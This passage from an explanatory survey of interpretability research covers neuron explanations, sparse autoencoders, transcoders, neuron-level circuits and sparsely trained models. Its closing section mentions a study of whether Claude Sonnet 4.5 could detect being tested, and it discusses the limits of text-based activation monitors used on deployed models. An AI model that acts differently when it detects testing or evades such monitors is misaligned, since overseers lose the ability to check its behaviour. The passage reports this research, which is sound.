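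A low score can have causes other than an unreadable neuron, though people often took these numbers as a measure of unreadability. The explanation may be poor, or GPT-4 may predict the neuron's activations badly from a good explanation. GPT-4's explanations scored below those of humans, and asking it to think of counterexamples and revise its explanations raised the scores. The 1.7% is therefore closer to a lower limit on the share of neurons that have a short explanation.

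A high score reflects only what activates a neuron, not what the neuron does. A neuron that is active on full stops would get the same score whether it was preparing a capital letter or counting sentences. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested whether neurons are active on all and only the texts that fit their explanations, and whether changing a neuron changes how the model handles the concept in the explanation. Even the explanations that GPT-4 was most confident about had high error rates and little or no causal effect.

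### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Many researchers concluded that the neuron was the wrong unit and trained separate networks to find better ones. A sparse autoencoder takes a vector $x$ from inside the model, such as the residual stream at one position, and tries to rebuild it from a small number of features:

$$f=\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,f+b_{\text{dec}}$$

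Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the direction that activates one feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is what this feature contributes to the copy $\hat{x}$. There are usually many more features than $x$ has dimensions. Training minimises the copying error plus a penalty on activity:

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The penalty favors representing each vector with a few features rather than many. If the model stores more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, the penalty should push the autoencoder toward those features. For example, a model might store three rare features in two dimensions, as directions 120 degrees apart. The vector for one of them is (−0.5, 0.87), which needs two numbers in the original coordinates but only one active feature in a dictionary of those three directions.

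A sparse autoencoder describes what a layer's activity contains, but not how the MLP computes it. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives an example. Changing one input may show that a feature for Polish surnames before the MLP activates some feature after it. But the later feature typically combines very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so the experiment doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate it, or whether Polish ones always do.

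A transcoder uses the same two equations but has a different target. It reads the MLP's input and has to produce the MLP's output:

$$z=\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \text{TC}(x)=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

$$\text{loss}=\lVert \text{MLP}(x)-\text{TC}(x)\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i$$

This is the equation of an ordinary layer of ReLU neurons. A transcoder is thus a wider MLP that someone has trained to imitate the original one with few neurons active at a time. The benefit is that connections become simple. The direct contribution of an early feature $i$ to the input of a later feature $j$ at the same position is

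$$z_i\,(d_i\cdot e_j)$$

where $d_i$ is the early feature's decoder column and $e_j$ the later feature's encoder row. Only $z_i$ depends on the text, so the weights alone show how strongly the two are connected in general. Dunefsky and colleagues could multiply a feature's encoder by the token vectors and find that "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski" would activate it most, which points to Slavic surnames, without running any text.

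In a blind comparison, 41 of 50 random transcoder features were judged interpretable, against 38 of 50 from a sparse autoencoder. The judgments were based on the examples that activated each feature most strongly, which can be misleading for learned features just as they can for neurons.

Later work was less encouraging. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, by 2024 and 2025 teams mapping the same model had produced different maps, and features that had seemed crisp turned out to be vague. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, searched for paraphrases that change which features are active. They compared the 20 strongest features before and after each paraphrase, measuring overlap as the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either, so sharing 16 of 20 gives 16/24,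 or 0.67. When they replaced a single word with a synonym, the average overlap across layers fell to between 0.37 and 0.79, depending on the model and the type of dictionary. When a language model rewrote the whole sentence, the overlap was between 0.13 and 0.54. In one example, a synonym swap changed the active features from ones indicating culture in the sense of growing a pathogen to ones indicating workplace culture.

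These figures are for the most damaging paraphrases the search found, so typical ones should do less harm. Part of the change would also be expected from a faithful dictionary, because GPT-2's own next-word prediction changed for 21% of the one-word paraphrases.

### Circuits made of neurons

Few researchers had run the same tests on plain neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* compares neurons with autoencoder features on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", for example, the model should give "are" a higher logit than "is". In harder sentences, other nouns come between the subject and the verb. The score is the logit of the correct form minus the logit of the incorrect one. The researchers ranked all units by importance on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the top ones, set the rest to their averages, and tested the result on 40 new pairs.

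They used two measures. Faithfulness is the share of the model's score that survives when only the circuit is left. Completeness is the share that survives when one removes the circuit. Both count from the score with every unit averaged. If the full model scores 5, the averaged model 1, the circuit alone 4.6, and the model without the circuit 1.2, then

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{4.6-1}{5-1}=0.9,\qquad \text{completeness}=\frac{1.2-1}{5-1}=0.05$$

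A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness, meaning it reproduces the model's behaviour on its own, and 0 on completeness, meaning the rest of the model can't produce the behaviour without it. A circuit of about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons came close to both scores, and 100 neurons were enough to control the behaviour. Circuits built from the same number of autoencoder features did no better.

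Earlier comparisons had found neurons much worse than learned features, and the researchers trace the difference from their own results to two choices. The more important one is where to measure. Previous work had compared learned features with the coordinates of the MLP's output, after the down-projection, the matrix of output weights that turns 14,336 activations into a residual vector of 4,096 numbers. If only one neuron in the layer is active, its activity is a single number before this matrix but is spread over as many as 4,096 coordinates after it, so a circuit built from output coordinates needs many of them to keep the neuron's effect. The nonlinearity gives the neurons a privileged basis, and nothing comparable acts on the output. Measuring before the down-projection shrank the circuits about a hundredfold.

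The other choice is how to rank the neurons. Swapping each one separately would take hundreds of thousands of runs, so researchers estimate a neuron's importance by multiplying the change in its activation by the gradient, which measures how fast the score changes with that activation. The estimate is exact if the rest of the network responds linearly. When it doesn't, the usual remedy is Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient at several points between two inputs. This method is slow, and noisy in deep networks.

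The researchers used a method called RelP instead. For the ranking only, it replaces each nonlinear step with a linear one that gives the same output on the input at hand. For example, attention weights stay fixed at their values on that input. Products need an extra rule because multiplying each input by its gradient counts the product twice. If a = 3 and b = 4, the product is 12, but a gets a credit of 3 × 4 = 12 and b gets 4 × 3 = 12, for a total of 24. RelP halves both credits so that they add up to 12. Gated neurons like Llama's multiply two quantities, so this error would otherwise recur in every layer. With RelP, the remaining gap between neurons and autoencoder features disappeared. The final tests always ran on the original model, so a poor ranking could make a circuit look worse than it is but not better.

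A small circuit is not necessarily readable, since 200 neurons can control verb agreement even if each of them also does ten other things. In their second case, which bears more directly on readability, the researchers asked Llama for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires getting from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Their method picked out 257 neurons. Using a more developed version of the 2023 approach to describe neurons automatically, they chose 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. For most of 50 such questions, turning down a single neuron in layer 23 changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

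The "state" group, however, never changed the top answer, and the explanation leaves out the other 234 neurons. The researchers acknowledge that circuits of this size still contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Transcoder features that match a neuron

If neurons and learned features give equally small circuits, they may partly be the same thing. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) looked for this overlap in 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 27 billion parameters. A transcoder feature's encoder and decoder correspond to a neuron's input and output weights, so the two can be compared directly.

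In these models, a neuron has two sets of input weights, giving a gate value $g$ and a second value $u$. When $g$ is large, the activation is close to their product, and

$$g\,u=\tfrac14\left[(g+u)^2-(g-u)^2\right]$$

A strongly positive activation therefore needs an input along the sum of the two weight vectors, and a strongly negative one needs an input along their difference. Shabalin and Piotrowski treated each neuron as two units, one for each sign. They called a feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both had cosine similarities above about 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same unit. Two random directions in 2,500 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so such matches are very unlikely to arise by chance. In most of the transcoders, the neuron features formed a separate cluster.

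In the late layers, neuron features accounted for more than half of all feature activity. In the Gemma models their share ranged from 58% to 83%, although they made up only 6% to 37% of the dictionaries. They are active far more often than other features. In early layers they are rare. Their share of activity also depends heavily on how the transcoder is trained. It was only 13% to 25% in the transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained themselves for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, which keep a fixed number of features active.

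Better evidence that neuron features matter is that the other features rarely reappear when the transcoder is retrained and do little to match how the MLP responds to small changes in its input. The researchers trained the same transcoder twice from different random starts. With 32,000 features, about 9,800 appeared in both runs, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. With a million, only 22,000 appeared in both, about half of them neuron features. The researchers also compared how each transcoder's output and the MLP's output respond to small input changes. The similarity was about 0.3 for the whole transcoder and about the same for the neuron features alone, but only 0.05 for all the others. Even 0.3 is low for something meant to stand in for the MLP.

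A small set of neurons can also approximate a full MLP layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the few dozen strongest neurons at each position and corrected the layer's output with one trained linear map. The model's predictions stayed closer to the original's than when transcoders replaced the layer, although the transcoders reproduced the layer's output more accurately. Some of what a transcoder learns to reproduce apparently has little effect on the model's predictions.

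Neurons are still not clean units. In an automatic test, the examples that activated a neuron most strongly were about as easy to tell apart from other units' examples as those of a transcoder feature. With examples sampled from the whole range of activations, neurons did noticeably worse. A typical neuron feature is active only about a third as often as its neuron, on a subset of the same texts, so a transcoder feature can amount to a neuron without its weaker and more mixed activity.

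Neurons also miss fine distinctions. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers picked the neuron and the transcoder feature that best indicated whether the phrase was present. The chosen neurons scored an average of 0.988 out of 1, but the text that activated each unit most contained the phrase for 75.6% of the transcoder features and almost none of the neurons. A neuron can separate texts with and without a phrase because it responds somewhat to the phrase and much more to something else. In another case, the Russian word for "red" activated three neurons in Gemma, each with several meanings, while the transcoder had features for "red" that combined two to four neurons. Here the neuron seems to be the wrong unit, though Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how much such features belong to the model and how much they are artifacts of the transcoder.

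### Is a mixed neuron really mixed?

In an essay published on 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who helped start OpenAI's 2023 project and now works at the company Goodfire, says he now thinks the cat-and-car neuron, the standard example of a polysemantic neuron, detects a pointed, V-shaped outline. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

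The negative cases are important because a theme that fits only the strongest examples is easy to find. "V-shaped" also predicts which animals should not activate the neuron, and the dobermann does not activate it, as predicted.

Cammarata calls the general pattern recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts with one meaning and adds related ones. Cammarata contrasts this with superposition, in which a neuron represents unrelated features that rarely occur together. *I Can See Everything*, by thezvi, repeats an example from Cammarata's essay, a language model neuron that first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and later to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative sides, counted separately) have one main function, about 7% have two related functions,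 and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

In a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL, the network studied in 2023, Cammarata judged that about 70% had one main meaning. This figure isn't comparable to the earlier 1.7%, which counted neurons whose activations a sentence could predict well enough to explain half the variance. The 70% is based on a judgment about what a neuron's examples share, and it allows for offshoots of the main meaning. Nobody has published how many of the 500 would pass the 2023 test.

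Neel Nanda thinks the essay's standard for a single meaning is too loose and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he called it "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He also doubts that knowing most of what a neuron does gives a complete picture, since the neuron could act unexpectedly in combination with others. This objection matters more for safety, and the toy networks support it. In modular addition, researchers could see each neuron's frequency before they understood how the neurons in a group cancel one another's errors. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and promised a technical paper with the details.

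### What changes as models grow

One way to find neurons that are probably meaningful is to look for those that appear in several models. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues ran pairs of independently trained language models on the same 10 million tokens and correlated every neuron in one with every neuron in the other (*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, June 2026). They kept the pairs of neurons that were each other's closest match and called them Rosetta neurons. Untrained networks had hardly any.

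Across models with 40,000 to 2 million neurons, the number of Rosetta neurons grows as a power of the total, with an exponent between 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share falls by 60%. Rosetta neurons are also more specialised in larger models, where more of them respond to code and mathematics. One in Pythia-6.9B identified JavaScript in a mixed collection of code with an F1 score of 0.98, while a non-Rosetta neuron that also responds to JavaScript scored 0.09.

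Dravid and colleagues explain the growth with a small model of how a network shares out its neurons:

1. Rank the features by importance, and let the importance of feature $r$ fall as $r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ above 1.
2. Let $s_r$ measure how cleanly a single neuron represents feature $r$. Assume that cleaner is better with diminishing returns, so the benefit is $r^{-\beta}\log(1+s_r)$, and that the total of all $s_r$ can't exceed a budget proportional to the number of neurons, $N$.
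3. At the best allocation, an extra bit of budget is worth the same for every feature that gets any. This gives $s_r=(r_0/r)^{\beta}-1$ up to some rank $r_0$, and zero beyond it.
4. Adding up these values gives a total of roughly $r_0^{\beta}$. Since that must equal the budget, $r_0$ grows as $N^{1/\beta}$.

The number of cleanly represented features therefore grows more slowly than the network. An exponent between 0.5 and 0.7 corresponds to a $\beta$ between about 1.4 and 2. The model also predicts that features already inside the limit get cleaner as $N$ rises, while the rest stay mixed. But it assumes that the network has more features than neurons, so its good fit can't show that superposition is the cause.

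To test the prediction, the researchers checked whether a neuron's output weights favour a few tokens. This selectivity increased with model size for Rosetta neurons and stayed near zero for the others. The result seems to contradict Cammarata's claim that nearly all neurons in large models have one main job, but it doesn't show that the other neurons lack one, because the measure captures only a neuron's direct effect on the next token. A neuron that passes a clear signal to a later layer would also look unselective.

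### Training networks to have readable neurons

Another approach is to train the network so that its neurons are good units of analysis. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this in November 2025 by setting all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand remained nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, which discourages the network from spreading one concept over many neurons. The bracket-counting circuit described earlier came from this work.

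On 20 simple tasks in Python code, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicts text equally well. The clearest circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the first MLP, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head in layer 10 finds the position that the first neuron marked and copies the second neuron's signal from there, which lets the model predict the matching mark. The circuit has nine connections. The network still does the task when everything else is set to its average, and it does much worse without the circuit.

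Even in these sparse models, some parts of the circuits respond to other things elsewhere in the training data. Understanding one circuit took about a day's work. The bigger drawback is inefficiency, which is why Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match the most advanced ones. They also had trouble keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In other experiments, they trained sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with learned maps that translate between the two, but these results are preliminary.

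Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, limit the activations instead. Their small model, trained on children's stories, has 8,192 neurons per layer, of which only eight can be active at any position. They tested its neurons with a simpler version of the 2023 method, in which a language model describes a neuron and then uses the description to decide which of 20 new passages activate it. The language model was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in an ordinary model with the same prediction error and 50% for guessing.

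Because this model's units are known, it can also be used to test the dictionaries. Korznikov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder on one layer, giving both the correct number of features and the correct number active at once. They matched each real neuron to the learned feature with the most similar output weights, and the average similarity was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the autoencoder. This favours transcoders, but they can miss the true units even when given the correct feature counts, which nobody knows for a real language model.

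When the researchers then trained a dense layer to imitate the sparse one, each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons. Superposition can therefore produce badly mixed neurons in a model of simple real text. This result doesn't show whether superposition accounts for the mixed neurons in Llama or Gemma, and Cammarata's examples suggest that it accounts for fewer of them than people thought.

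### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team had done much of the work on superposition and sparse autoencoders. On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team would focus less on explaining networks completely and more on safety work that can produce results within 18 months. The team has found it hard to fully explain a model's mechanisms. It has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already builds on these tools to monitor its deployed models.

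Nanda's group at Google DeepMind had made a similar shift a year earlier. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that one influence on this shift was Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could detect when it was being tested.

A monitor that uses a tool to turn a model's activity into text doesn't have to choose between neurons and learned features, but it loses the kind of check that made the toy cases convincing. Nanda and colleagues could replace a neuron in the modular-addition network with a formula and see whether the network still answered correctly. A sentence about a model's internal state can't be substituted in this way, and there is usually no independent record of that state to compare it with. Lindsey's team doesn't consider the tools reliable enough yet to be the main line of defence.
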